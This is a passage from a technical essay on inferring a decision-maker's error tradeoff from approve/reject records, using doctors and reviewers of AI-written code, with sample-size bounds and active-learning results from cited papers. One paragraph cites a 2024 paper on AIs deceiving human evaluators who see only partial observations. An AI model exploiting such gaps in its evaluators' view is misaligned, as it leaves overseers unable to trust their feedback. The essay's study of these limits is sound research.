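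All these results take the posterior probabilities as given, an assumption that Laidlaw and Russell concede rarely holds.

If the analyst's probabilities are wrong, more decisions won't correct the estimate, but they will make the analyst more confident in it. Suppose the analyst believes that drafts near a reviewer's threshold are 95% likely to be acceptable when the true figure is 90%. The estimate of c will settle at 0.95, and the inferred cost ratio will be 19 instead of 9.

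Erratic errors in the probabilities are at least visible, because they scramble the order of the cases. The reviewer then seems to have approved some drafts that were less likely to be acceptable than others they rejected. No threshold fits every decision, so the simple estimator cannot produce an estimate. The reviewer may have been consistent, but the record looks the same as an inconsistent reviewer's.

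Estimating the probabilities well can take more work than collecting the decisions. If 90% of a group of similar drafts are acceptable, an analyst needs about 140 drafts correctly labelled acceptable or unacceptable to estimate that share to within 0.05. If 99% are acceptable, estimating the share to within 0.003 takes about 4,200. A statistical model can pool information across groups, but halving the error still takes about four times as many labels, as in an opinion poll. For AI outputs, each label may require an expert to check the work thoroughly, the effort that the reviewer's quick judgement was meant to save.

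Another option is to ask decision-makers what they believe. This is difficult with a busy doctor but easy with a language model, since an experimenter can ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for four medical diagnosis tasks with four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The paper then estimated the losses that best explained each model's decisions, given its stated probabilities.

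Their method allows for some randomness in the decisions, so it still works when no threshold fits perfectly. Random noise that moved the stated probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical estimated cost ratio by no more than 2.5%. But the estimate could still be wrong if a model's stated probabilities are all too high or all too low compared with the ones it acts on.

### Thresholds that do not minimise expected loss

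The same experiment tested whether the models act as though they minimise expected loss. The fitted losses accounted for between 61% and 82% of each model's ordinary decisions, while the losses the models gave when prompted for them accounted for only 24% to 60%. When the prompt included the true probability of illness, the fitted losses accounted for 90% or more of the decisions, but they had changed, and the models now behaved as if deferring carried a larger loss. Supplying the probability was supposed to change only the models' beliefs, but it also changed their apparent preferences.

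Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found more basic failures in small models (up to 12 billion parameters). They described cases from 20 datasets and asked the models for the probability of an event, then gave the same evidence with the costs of the two errors and asked for a decision. In one case, giving a student unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so a coherent model should provide support if it thinks a dropout is at least 9.1% likely. The models often made decisions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated, and they changed their probabilities when they saw the costs. Training on worked decisions made them substantially more coherent.

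If a reviewer's beliefs shift with the stakes, an analyst can't separate those beliefs from c by measuring them in a neutral setting. A reviewer who becomes more pessimistic about a draft after learning that an error would be serious will reject more drafts than c and the neutral beliefs imply, and the analyst will attribute all of the extra strictness to c.

Doctors depart from expected loss in other ways. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat when the ratio of benefit to harm was lower, as a threshold rule predicts. But expected utility, the theory behind the thresholds used here, explained their choices less well than a model that combines calculation with intuition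 and regret. The odds of matching a participant's choice were about 2.6 times higher with the combined model. (The abstract gives this figure for a different comparison, but its confidence intervals show that it swapped two numbers.)

Poor arithmetic alone can't explain the participants' choices, since the first description of each illness gave the probability above which treatment was justified. But the study is weak evidence about the exact thresholds, because it was small and used hypothetical patients. The probability of disease was also 50% in all the blood clot cases, so those decisions show only whether the threshold was above or below 50%.

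The combined model matters for inverse decision theory because it still predicts a threshold, only in a different place. The doctor treats when the probability of disease reaches

T × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (H₁/H₂) × (1 − B₁/H₁)].

Here T is the expected-utility threshold, and γ measures the influence of intuition, from 0 (none) to 1. H₂ is the harm of unnecessary treatment according to the medical evidence, H₁ is that harm as the doctor feels it, and B₁ is the felt loss from failing to help a patient who needed treatment.

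Suppose the benefit is nine times the harm according to the evidence, so T = 0.1. Suppose also that a doctor has γ = 0.5, feels the harm twice as strongly as the evidence warrants, and feels a failure to help half as strongly as the harm. The doctor's threshold is then 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.15. An analyst would see a consistent doctor and conclude that c is 0.15, which makes a missed case 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Whether this conclusion is a mistake depends on whether the regret is part of what the doctor values or a distortion the doctor would rather be without. The decisions look the same in either case.

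Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that their analysis is limited by its assumption that people minimise expected loss. An analyst can use their theorems to locate the threshold of anyone who applies one consistently to the true probabilities. But to interpret that threshold as a measure of how bad the person considers one error relative to the other, the analyst has to assume that the person chose it by minimising expected loss.

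### The most informative decisions are the hardest

The whole method depends on cases near the threshold, which are also the ones people find hardest. Laidlaw and Russell discuss this tension in an appendix. People are most likely to get easy decisions right, but those decisions carry the least information about their preferences.

Close cases are hard under the threshold rule because the expected losses from approving and rejecting differ by c − q, which shrinks to zero as q approaches the threshold. For the help desk reviewer in the first example, one unit of loss was 100 minutes of staff time, so approving a draft at q = 0.88 instead of rejecting it wastes an average of 2 minutes, while approving one at q = 0.5 wastes 40. The reviewer has little reason to think hard about the first draft and would rarely learn from experience that approving it was wrong.

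Small lapses of this kind can badly mislead an analyst. Suppose the reviewer really has c = 0.9 but approves everything from 0.8 upwards, and that the density of drafts in this range is 1. One draft in ten then falls between the two thresholds, and approving it loses 5 minutes on average, which is half a minute per draft over all drafts. The reviewer is doing well by any ordinary standard, but the analyst will infer a cost ratio of 4 instead of 9. Laidlaw and Russell prove more generally that an observer can't always identify the loss parameter of someone who is only close to optimal.

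An analyst who can choose which cases to show a reviewer could pick more cases near the threshold, and would then rely even more on the reviewer's hardest judgements.

Many reviewers can also avoid close calls by passing them to someone else. The record of approvals and rejections then has a hole exactly where the informative cases would have been. But the choice to escalate is informative too. Suppose escalating always costs d, on the same scale as c. The reviewer should reject when q is below d/(1 − c), approve when q is above 1 − d/c, and escalate in between. The analyst now has two thresholds from which to find two unknowns, and the cost ratio works out as

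c/(1 − c) = (lower threshold) / (1 − upper threshold).

If a reviewer rejects below 0.60, approves above 0.95 and escalates the rest, the ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so c is about 0.92. The analyst can infer this even though the reviewer escalates every draft near 0.92. But the ratio is sensitive to the upper threshold, and if the analyst knows only that this threshold is between 0.93 and 0.97, the ratio could be anywhere from about 8.6 to 20.

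## An emergency doctor who ignores some of the evidence

The doctor in the previous section used all the available evidence, but real decision-makers often don't. In the experiment reported in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), some evaluators could choose how many signals to acquire about each candidate. They acquired 2.3 on average, far fewer than a Bayesian decision-maker would have. Evaluators who couldn't choose earned significantly more from their evaluations, even after subtracting five cents per signal from both groups' earnings.

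A doctor may likewise decide before the blood tests are back, and a code reviewer may never open the test results. Laidlaw and Russell model such people as choosing the best decision rule from a limited set, called a hypothesis class. Inferring a person's tradeoff between false approvals and false rejections is much easier if the analyst knows that person's hypothesis class.

### When the analyst knows what the doctor used

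Suppose a doctor with c = 0.1 uses each patient's history and heart tracing but ignores the blood test. The figures below are invented and cover 2,000 patients.

| History and tracing | Blood test | Patients | Heart attacks | Probability given all the evidence | Probability given history and tracing | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | Positive | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Treat |
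| Worrying | Negative | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Treat |
| Mild | Positive | 100 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.08 | Don't treat |
| Mild | Negative | 900 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Don't treat |

The 1,000 patients with worrying signs all look alike to this doctor. Of these, 20% are having a heart attack, which is above the doctor's threshold of 10%, so the doctor treats all 1,000. Patients with mild signs have an 8% probability of having a heart attack, so the doctor treats none of them.

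An analyst who assumed that the doctor had used the blood test would find no threshold that fits the decisions, because the doctor treated patients with a 5% probability of a heart attack and left others with a 62% probability untreated. An analyst who knows that the doctor ignored the test can use the probabilities given history and tracing alone, and will correctly conclude that c is between 0.08 and 0.20. More varied histories and tracings would narrow the range.

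Laidlaw and Russell generalise this to any hypothesis class that is monotone, meaning that for any two rules in it, one approves everything the other approves and possibly more. "Treat above 10%" and "treat above 20%" meet this condition if both thresholds apply to the same probability. A class that contains "treat everyone over 60" and "treat everyone with an abnormal tracing" is not monotone, because each rule treats some patients whom the other doesn't.

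In a monotone class, the best rule approves fewer cases as c rises. Each case therefore has a value of c at which the best rule stops approving it, and this value is the case's induced posterior probability. A rater who uses the best rule in the class approves a case when its induced posterior probability is above c and rejects it when the probability is below c. For a rater who ignores some features but uses the others well, the induced posterior probability is the probability that the output is acceptable given the features they use.

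The definition also covers cruder habits, such as approving every draft that scores at or above a cutoff. Suppose a reviewer scores drafts from 1 to 4 and can choose only the cutoff. Each score is equally common, and the acceptable shares are 10%, 50%, 40% and 90%, in order of score. The reviewer can't approve the 2s without also approving the 3s, although fewer of the 3s are acceptable. The best rule therefore approves both groups if c is below their average of 45%, and neither if c is above it. Both groups have an induced posterior probability of 0.45, even though the actual shares are 50% and 40%.

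Once the analyst has the induced posterior probabilities, the argument for the optimal doctor applies unchanged. Theorem 4.7 gives the same sample size, log(2/δ) / (p_c ε), except that p_c is now the density of the induced posterior probabilities near c. The formula is the same because having only partial evidence changes the probability that the doctor compares with the threshold, but not the threshold itself. The doctor still compares c(1 − q) with (1 − c)q, where q is the probability given what the doctor knows.

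Ignoring evidence can make a rater either easier or harder to study, because it changes p_c. A doctor who ignores the blood test may have more borderline patients, just like one who decides before the results are back. But if no patient has a probability above 0.4 based on history and tracing alone, a doctor with c = 0.5 who ignores the blood test will never treat anyone, and the analyst will learn only that c is at least 0.4.

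The estimate of c is useful even when the doctor's own decisions are poor. In the table, the doctor treats 800 patients unnecessarily and misses 80 heart attacks. An automated system that used both the same c and the blood test would treat only the patients with a positive result. It would treat only 78 patients unnecessarily and miss only 58 heart attacks.

### Finding out what a rater used

Hospital records can show which results were available when a doctor decided, and code review software can log which files a reviewer opened. A reviewer may open a file without reading it, so the log gives only an upper limit on what the reviewer used.

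The evidence may also differ from case to case. An evaluator who can stop looking at any time might consider one signal for one candidate and four for the next. If the decision to stop depends only on the signals already seen, it gives no further information about the candidate, so the analyst can calculate each probability from the signals the evaluator saw and compare them all with one threshold.

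If the rater can give a probability, as the language models did in the experiment by Yamin and colleagues, the analyst may not need to know which evidence produced it. A model that used only half of a patient's record could still give the right probability based on that half. The analyst could then use that probability directly, provided the model also based its decision on it.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, reaches a similar result in a more general setting. It considers an evaluator who judges a whole sequence of an AI system's behaviour by the features they believe the sequence has. If the learner knows everything about how the evaluator forms beliefs and gives feedback, it can infer the evaluator's values up to a specified ambiguity, which disappears for belief models that the paper calls complete.

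The identifiability results in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) likewise require the learner to know what the human believes after each observation. As with the emergency doctor, uncertainty can help the learner. The paper finds that noise in what the human observes can, under certain assumptions, make the human's values identifiable. The mathematical condition that would guarantee this usually fails if each situation always produces the same observation.

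### Why being nearly optimal is not enough

With c = 0.1, the doctor who ignores the blood test has an expected loss of 0.076 per patient from the decisions in the table, compared with 0.030 for the best use of all the evidence. But the analyst can still recover c because they know what kind of mistake the doctor makes.

Assuming only that a rater is close to optimal, without saying how they fall short, is not enough to determine their loss parameter. Laidlaw and Russell's Lemma C.1 shows that two raters with different loss parameters can each come within a given margin of their own lowest possible expected loss while making exactly the same decisions, so more data would not distinguish them.

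If cases have a density of p between a rater's actual threshold t and the right one, c, then using t adds p(c − t)²/2 to the expected loss. If we assume only that the rater's expected loss is within Δ of optimal, c could be anywhere within √(2Δ/p) of the observed threshold. The help desk reviewer who approved everything from 0.8 upwards was within half a minute per draft of optimal, or Δ = 0.005. With p = 1, an analyst who knew only that margin could conclude only that c was between 0.7 and 0.9, which means a cost ratio between 2.3 and 9.

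Because of the square root, tightening the margin narrows the range for c only slowly. To locate c within 0.01 in this example, the analyst would have to know that the reviewer wastes no more than 0.3 seconds per draft on average. That assumption would be hard to justify for any human reviewer.

### Two reviewers with the same record

Often the analyst knows that a rater ignores some of the evidence but doesn't know which part. Laidlaw and Russell show in Lemma D.3 that even unlimited data may then not be enough to determine c. They construct two decision-makers who look at different features and make identical decisions, although one has c = 2/5 and the other c = 3/5.

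An invented example with the same structure shows how this can happen. Two reviewers assess 2,000 pieces of AI-written code. One judges only by how many tests pass, and the other only by how well the explanation reads. Each reviewer sorts the code into four groups of 500, from best to worst. The table gives the share of acceptable code in each group.

| Group | Sorted by tests passed | Sorted by explanation | Decision |
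|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 99% | 79% | Approve |
| Second | 41% | 61% | Approve |
| Third | 39% | 59% | Reject |
| Worst | 21% | 1% | Reject |

Suppose the 1,000 pieces with the best test results also have the 1,000 best explanations, though in a different order. The two reviewers then approve the same code. This is consistent with the figures, since both ways of sorting put 700 acceptable pieces among the approved code and 300 among the rejected.

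The reviewer who checks tests approves a group that is 41% acceptable and rejects one that is 39% acceptable, so that reviewer's c is about 0.4. By the same reasoning, the reviewer who reads explanations has a c of about 0.6. The first reviewer considers a false approval about two-thirds as bad as a false rejection, and the second considers it about 1.5 times as bad. An analyst who sees only the decisions can't even tell which error the reviewer considers worse.

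Assuming that the reviewers used all the evidence would not solve the problem. Suppose that, within both the approved half and the rejected half, test results and explanations are independent among acceptable code and also among unacceptable code. Then approved code in the second group on both measures is only about 32% likely to be acceptable, while rejected code in the third group on both is about 68% likely to be acceptable. Both reviewers would look irrational, although each makes the best possible use of the evidence they consider.

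The ambiguity depends on both kinds of evidence dividing the code into the same approved and rejected groups. If some code passed nearly all its tests but had a very bad explanation, the reviewer who checks tests would approve it and the other would reject it. Such code may be rare in ordinary work because the same model writes the code and the explanation, and does both well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones.

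### How many decisions unknown ignorance takes

Laidlaw and Russell rule out such perfect coincidences with a condition called MD-smoothness, where MD stands for minimum disagreement. The minimum disagreement is the share of cases in which a rater's rule differs from the closest rule based on some other set of features. MD-smoothness requires that this share not change abruptly when the rater's c changes a little.

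The two code reviewers violate the condition. At c = 0.4, a rule about explanations perfectly imitates the reviewer who checks tests. If that reviewer's c rises to 0.42, they start rejecting the second group and approve only the code with the best test results. Explanations don't divide the code that way, so this tiny change in c makes the imitation imperfect.

Under MD-smoothness, an analyst can look for any combination of features and threshold that reproduces all the decisions. Theorem 4.10 guarantees that the resulting estimate is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions is of the order of

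(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c,

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. Here α is larger when the minimum disagreement can change faster. The 1/ε² term dominates when ε is small.

In the theorem, d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of all rules the rater might be using, whatever features those rules rely on. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of approvals and rejections. Rules that set different thresholds on the same score have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can approve the lower-scoring of two cases and reject the higher-scoring one.

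This sounds discouraging when there are many features, since the number of possible combinations is huge. But if the rater uses only s of n features, Laidlaw and Russell show that the VC dimension grows no faster than s log n. (They write the number of features as d too, so their result reads s log d.)

Counting the possible patterns shows why. There are 4,526 ways to choose up to three of 30 features. If 17 cases each have a different probability, any one choice of features gives at most 18 patterns of decisions as the threshold moves, so all the choices together give at most 81,468. That is fewer than the 131,072 possible patterns of 17 decisions, so the VC dimension can't be more than 16. With 300 features instead of 30, the same count gives a limit of 26. The analyst can therefore consider many features that the rater might have used without raising the limit much, as long as the rater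 used only a few of them.

A precise estimate takes many more decisions here, since at ε = 0.05, 1/ε is 20 and 1/ε² is 400. The reason is related to the problem with nearly optimal raters, where an error of ε in the threshold adds only about p_c ε²/2 to the expected loss. A rule that uses the wrong features and a c that is wrong by ε can therefore disagree with the rater in only about a p_c ε² share of cases, so it takes about 1/(p_c ε²) decisions to observe a disagreement.

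The constants weaken the guarantee further. The proof requires the fitted rule to disagree with the rater on at most a share p_c ε²/36 of cases, which is one case in 14,400 when p_c = 1 and ε = 0.05. The analyst needs about 43,000 decisions to rule out, with 95% confidence, a single wrong rule that disagrees that often, and there are many wrong rules to rule out. If the analyst knows which evidence the rater used, 74 decisions are enough. At 100 drafts a day, a reviewer would make 74 decisions within a day but need more than 400 working days to make 43,000.

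The figure of 43,000 comes from a proof that has to cover difficult cases, so a typical reviewer might need far fewer. The lower bounds in the paper's Appendix D show how much of the cost is unavoidable. Theorem D.1 shows that some problems require a number of decisions proportional to 1/(p_c ε²), whatever method the analyst uses. Theorem D.2 shows that the number must also grow with the flexibility of the rules, at least in proportion to √d/(p_c ε). (The appendix's introduction gives 1/ε² in this second bound, but the theorem and its proof give 1/ε.)

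These bounds leave a gap. With p_c = 1, ε = 0.05 and d = 16, and ignoring constants, the guarantee requires 16 × 400 = 6,400 decisions, while the lower bounds are 400 and 4 × 20 = 80. The paper leaves open whether an analyst needs d times as many decisions as the lower bound of 400, or whether a better method or proof could reduce the number.

### Treating ignorance as an uncertain threshold

Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, extend the theory without asking which features a rater uses. They assume only that the rater approves an output more often when its true probability of being acceptable is higher. They prove that such a rater is equivalent to one who draws a random threshold for each case, which lets the analyst estimate the middle of the threshold distribution. The same approach covers random mistakes and disagreements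 between raters.

They tested it on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, using simulated raters who saw a random subset of the features. With 30 decisions, ordinary inverse decision theory had an average error of 0.174 for raters with 15 features, 0.157 for raters with 25 and 0.195 for raters with all 30. Their own method, which chooses the cases to show the rater, had errors of 0.046, 0.061 and 0.047 for the same three groups. Showing raters only half the features therefore made little difference to the error of either method.

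This is encouraging, but Robertson and colleagues measured the error against the threshold that inverse decision theory gives on the entire training set. The experiment therefore shows that a small sample can give nearly the same answer as a large one, but not that the answer is the rater's c.

If a rater ignores some of the evidence, the middle of the threshold distribution can be far from c. Suppose that half of all drafts are acceptable and that there are two independent, equally informative clues, each following the bell curves of signal detection theory. A reviewer with c = 0.9 uses only one clue and approves a draft when that clue gives odds of at least 9 to 1 that it is acceptable. When both clues together give odds of 81 to 1, the reviewer's clue provides on average half of the evidence on a logarithmic scale, which is odds of 9 to 1, so the reviewer approves half of these drafts.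 An analyst who uses both clues will therefore find the middle of the thresholds at 81/82, or about 0.988, and infer that the reviewer considers a false approval 81 times as bad as a false rejection, instead of 9 times.

Robertson and colleagues avoid this error by assuming that raters can adjust their answers to steer the algorithm towards the right threshold. They do not need this assumption for rational raters, raters who make random mistakes or groups, but they do need it for raters with missing information. The assumption does not hold for a record of past decisions, because the reviewers were judging drafts and not trying to teach an algorithm.

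They also describe the slower rate for suboptimal raters as tight. At this rate, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions. Theorem D.1 supports that claim when the analyst doesn't know the hypothesis class. When the analyst knows the class and it is monotone, Theorem 4.7 gives a faster rate.

Economists have a similar problem with people who overlook some of their options. If a shopper buys tea but may not have noticed the coffee, the purchase does not show that they prefer tea. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) could infer no preferences for 63% of the subjects in an experiment when they used a standard model of limited attention. They then added the assumption that everyone compared at least two options before choosing. The model still described the subjects' behaviour almost as well, and it let them infer some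 preferences for every subject. In total, they recovered a third of the preferences that an observer could have inferred if the subjects had noticed every option.

An analyst of reviewers could similarly assume that every reviewer at least looks at the test results. This would rule out the reviewer who reads only explanations and settle whether c is 0.4 or 0.6. But the analyst would need other evidence for the assumption, since the approvals and rejections fit both reviewers equally well.

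### Ignorance without false beliefs

An analyst can infer c from a rater who hasn't seen much of the evidence, provided the analyst knows which evidence the rater uses and the rater is calibrated on it. The doctor in the first table hasn't seen the blood test results but correctly believes that patients with worrying signs have a 20% chance of a heart attack. If the doctor were wrong about such chances, the analyst could infer the wrong c, as with an overconfident reviewer.

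A reviewer whose beliefs stay the same can become miscalibrated when the model writing the code changes. Suppose a company adopts a new model that writes more polished explanations, and code whose explanation falls in the second-best group is now acceptable 45% of the time instead of 61%. The reviewer who reads only explanations has c = 0.6 and should start rejecting this code, but may keep approving it because the explanations look as good as before. An analyst with up-to-date probabilities would then infer that the reviewer's c is 0.45 or lower, mistaking an outdated belief for a greater tolerance of bad code.

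## Simulated raters, noisy answers and chosen test items

An analyst who studies an existing record depends on it containing cases near the threshold. In cooperative inverse decision theory, a method from Robertson and colleagues, the analyst chooses the cases. They describe it as a game between an expert, who knows the right threshold, and a computer, which has to find it. The computer shows the expert one case at a time, and both score higher the closer the computer's final estimate is to the expert's threshold. The game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

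Choosing which cases the rater judges saves a great many decisions if the rater never makes a mistake. It saves fewer if the rater makes mistakes, and the number saved depends on where they occur.

### Halving the range with each question

Suppose a reviewer has c = 0.9 and the analyst knows only that c is between 0 and 1. The analyst shows the reviewer a draft whose posterior probability q is in the middle of the remaining range for c, and repeats this after each answer.

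| Question | q of the draft | Decision | Remaining range for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Reject | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Reject | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | Reject | 0.875 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | Approve | 0.875 to 0.9375 |

The middle of the final range is about 0.906, which is off by at most 1/32, or 0.031. Castro and Nowak point out in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* that, in general, the error after n questions is at most 2^−(n+1). With a density of 1, the analyst needed 74 decisions from an ordinary record to be 95% sure of an error below 0.05. Here four questions guarantee it. An error below 0.003 takes eight questions instead of about 1,230 decisions.

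Robertson and colleagues prove that no other choice of cases does better on average if every value of c is equally likely at the start. A question at a point t leaves a range of length t with probability t, and a range of length 1 − t with probability 1 − t. The average length is t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest when t is one half.

The density near the threshold no longer affects how many decisions the reviewer has to make. A draft with the right q is equally useful whether such drafts are common or rare, as long as the analyst can find one.

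### Updating on answers that may be wrong

Simple halving can't recover from a wrong answer. If the reviewer carelessly approves the draft at 0.75, the analyst rules out every value above 0.75, including the true one. Probabilistic bisection, which Horstein devised in 1963, avoids this by making values less likely instead of ruling them out. The analyst keeps a probability distribution over c and always asks about its median.

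Suppose the reviewer gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The first update works as follows.

1. All values of c start out equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere and the median is 0.5. The analyst shows a draft with q = 0.5.
2. The reviewer rejects it. This answer is three times as likely if c is above 0.5 as if it is below. The analyst therefore multiplies the density above 0.5 by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and the density below it by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.
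3. There is now a 75% chance that c is above 0.5. The new median is 0.667, so the analyst next shows a draft with q = 0.667.

(The algorithm printed in the paper by Robertson and colleagues has the two multipliers the wrong way round, although the text describes the update correctly.)

If the reviewer also rejects the draft at 0.667, the median moves to 0.778. Suppose the reviewer then approves a draft at 0.778 by mistake. The median falls back to 0.704, but the analyst still gives a 25% chance to values above 0.778, and later answers can raise the median again.

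Mistakes make the search longer. An answer that is wrong a quarter of the time carries about 0.19 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a reliable answer, so even an ideal method needs about 21 such answers to learn as much as it would from four reliable ones. Castro and Nowak show that a version of the search that asks only about points on a grid has an average error of at most √2 × e^(−na²/2) after n questions, where a is the amount by which the chance of a correct answer exceeds one half. For this reviewer, a = 0.25, and the bound falls to 0.05 after 107 questions. Each further halving of the bound takes only about 22 more questions.

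### Where the mistakes occur

An analyst with an ordinary record can also allow for mistakes by choosing the threshold that agrees with the most decisions. This is a simple case of the maximum score method, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975 to study choices between two options. Manski assumed that people are influenced by factors the analyst can't see, and that the median of these factors is zero for any given visible evidence. Under this assumption, a reviewer approves more than half the drafts above the threshold and fewer than half of those below it.

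The number of decisions needed to estimate the reviewer's threshold depends on how the reviewer's mistakes are distributed. A threshold that is off by ε gives different answers from the true one only on cases that fall between the two, and the number of such cases in a record of m decisions is proportional to εm.

If the reviewer flips a quarter of all answers at random, the true threshold agrees with 75% of the decisions on these cases and the wrong one with 25%. The true threshold's expected lead is proportional to εm, while the random variation in that lead is proportional to √(εm). The lead clearly exceeds the variation once εm is large enough, so the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for a reviewer who never makes mistakes.

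People are more likely to make mistakes on close calls. If the reviewer's approval rate passes smoothly through 50% at the true threshold, that threshold's advantage over one ε away is proportional to ε on each case between them. The total advantage is then proportional to ε²m, which exceeds the chance variation only when ε³m is large, so the number of decisions needed grows as 1/ε³. Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, proved that Manski's estimator converges at this rate.

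An analyst who assumes more about how the approval rate rises with q can need fewer decisions. If the rate follows a logistic curve, for example, decisions far from the threshold also help to locate the curve, and the number needed grows only as 1/ε². But if the true curve has a different shape, the estimate may converge to the wrong threshold as data accumulate. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) achieves the 1/ε² rate without assuming an exact curve, but it has to restrict how the evidence is distributed. If the analyst knows only that the curve is smooth, the guaranteed rate lies between 1/ε² and 1/ε³.

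*An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues, 2015) gives corresponding rates for an analyst who chooses the cases. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Reviewer's mistakes | Decisions from a record | Decisions on chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common everywhere | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| More common near the threshold, shape of curve known | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
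| More common near the threshold, only the 50% point sought | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |

With ε = 0.05, the entries for a record are 20, 400 and 8,000. Halving ε doubles the number of decisions in the top row but multiplies it by eight in the bottom row. Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, suggest that perhaps the most common case in practice is one where the chance of a mistake approaches one half near the threshold.

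With such a reviewer, choosing the cases no longer exponentially reduces the number of answers needed, because the most informative cases are close to the threshold, where the answers are least reliable. Suppose the reviewer approves 60% of drafts that are 0.05 above the threshold and 52% of those that are 0.01 above it. For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, it needs about 65 answers at 0.05 and about 1,700 at 0.01.

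In *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) deal with this by asking repeatedly at one point until the direction is clear, and only then updating the distribution. The error shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the total number of answers. Robertson and colleagues use the same test, but with different cases that have similar values of q, because a person would recognise a repeated case.

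The test wastes answers if the rater turns out to be reliable. It needs at least ten answers at each point to be 95% sure of the direction, even if they all agree. Thirty answers would therefore settle at most three directions, although one answer per direction would have been enough for a perfectly consistent rater.

### What the simulations tested

Robertson and colleagues compared their method with ordinary inverse decision theory on three kinds of simulated rater. The first flipped a quarter of its answers at random. The second represented a group by drawing a new threshold for every case. The third gave slightly wrong weights to the two features that determined the true probability. Each rater judged 30 cases, and the researchers repeated each experiment 30 times. Their method approached the right threshold faster for all three kinds.

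The simulated raters within each group had similar thresholds, drawn from distributions with standard deviations between about 0.03 and 0.06. A group centred on 0.3 would rarely have included anyone above 0.45. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with reviewers whose thresholds are as far apart as 0.5 and 0.95.

The distortion of the evidence was also fairly mild. The true weight of each feature was 1, and the simulated rater used a weight between 0.8 and 1.2. Because the features varied symmetrically, the errors largely balanced out. For a rater with c = 0.9, the point at which the rater approves half the cases would stay between about 0.86 and 0.94. It moved to 0.988 in the earlier example of a reviewer who ignored one of two equally informative clues.

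The remaining experiment used breast cancer records, with simulated raters who saw 15, 25 or all 30 features. When the computer chose the cases, their respective errors after 15 decisions, averaged over 30 repetitions, were 0.063, 0.061 and 0.048. Ordinary inverse decision theory had errors of 0.176, 0.171 and 0.194.

Doubling the number of decisions to 30 reduced the new method's error from 0.063 to 0.046 for raters with 15 features but hardly changed it for the others, although successful bisection should have made it much smaller. The dataset may have had too few records with intermediate probabilities, so that the computer often had to use a poor match. That shortage would also explain why the ordinary method did so badly. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given an average error of 0.25, not much worse than the ordinary method's 0.194.

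None of these experiments used human subjects, which Robertson and colleagues name as the most important limitation. The results show that the method works when simulated raters make mistakes in the patterns the researchers programmed, but they don't show which patterns human raters follow.

### When the 50% point is not c

All the methods that allow for mistakes estimate the value of q at which a reviewer approves half the drafts. This 50% point equals c only if the mistakes are suitably balanced.

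Random lapses usually don't move the point where the approval rate passes 50%. A reviewer with c = 0.9 who approves 40% of drafts without reading them, and judges the rest perfectly, approves 40% of those below the threshold and all of those above it, so the rate still passes 50% at 0.9. If the reviewer approves 60% without reading them, the rate never falls to 50%, but the analyst can still see it jump at 0.9.

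Misjudgements that lean in one direction are more misleading. Suppose the same reviewer wrongly suspects a fault in 60% of drafts, and each suspicion lowers their estimate of the probability by 0.05. The reviewer now rejects most drafts with q between 0.90 and 0.95, so the 50% point is 0.95, which implies a cost ratio of 19 instead of 9. Ramdas and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the response curve is symmetric around the threshold, and they note that dropping it seems substantially difficult.

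Representing mistakes as a random threshold, as Robertson and colleagues do, does not solve this problem. The share of drafts a rater approves at a given q is then the share of thresholds at or below q. A rater with c = 0.9 who flips a quarter of all answers has a threshold of 0 for 25% of cases, 0.9 for 50% and 1 for 25%. This reproduces the approval rates exactly, but a threshold of 0 would mean that a false approval does not matter to the rater, and it is implausible that the rater believes this a quarter of the time. The distribution of thresholds describes the rater's behaviour, and only some of its spread may come from the rater's values.

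A group could produce the same approval rates if a quarter of its members approved everything, a quarter rejected everything and half had a threshold of 0.9. An analyst who pools the decisions can't distinguish this group from one careless person. To separate disagreement from inconsistency, the analyst needs several decisions from each person and a record of who made each one.

### What a group's median threshold means

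If the raters are individually consistent, the spread of their thresholds does describe disagreement among them. If five reviewers have thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.97, a majority approves a draft exactly when q is at least 0.8, so a majority vote applies the median threshold. The median also identifies the same policy whether the analyst works with c or with the cost ratio, which is 4 for the median reviewer. The average does not, because the average c is 0.764, equivalent to a cost ratio of 3.2, while the average cost ratio is 11.6.

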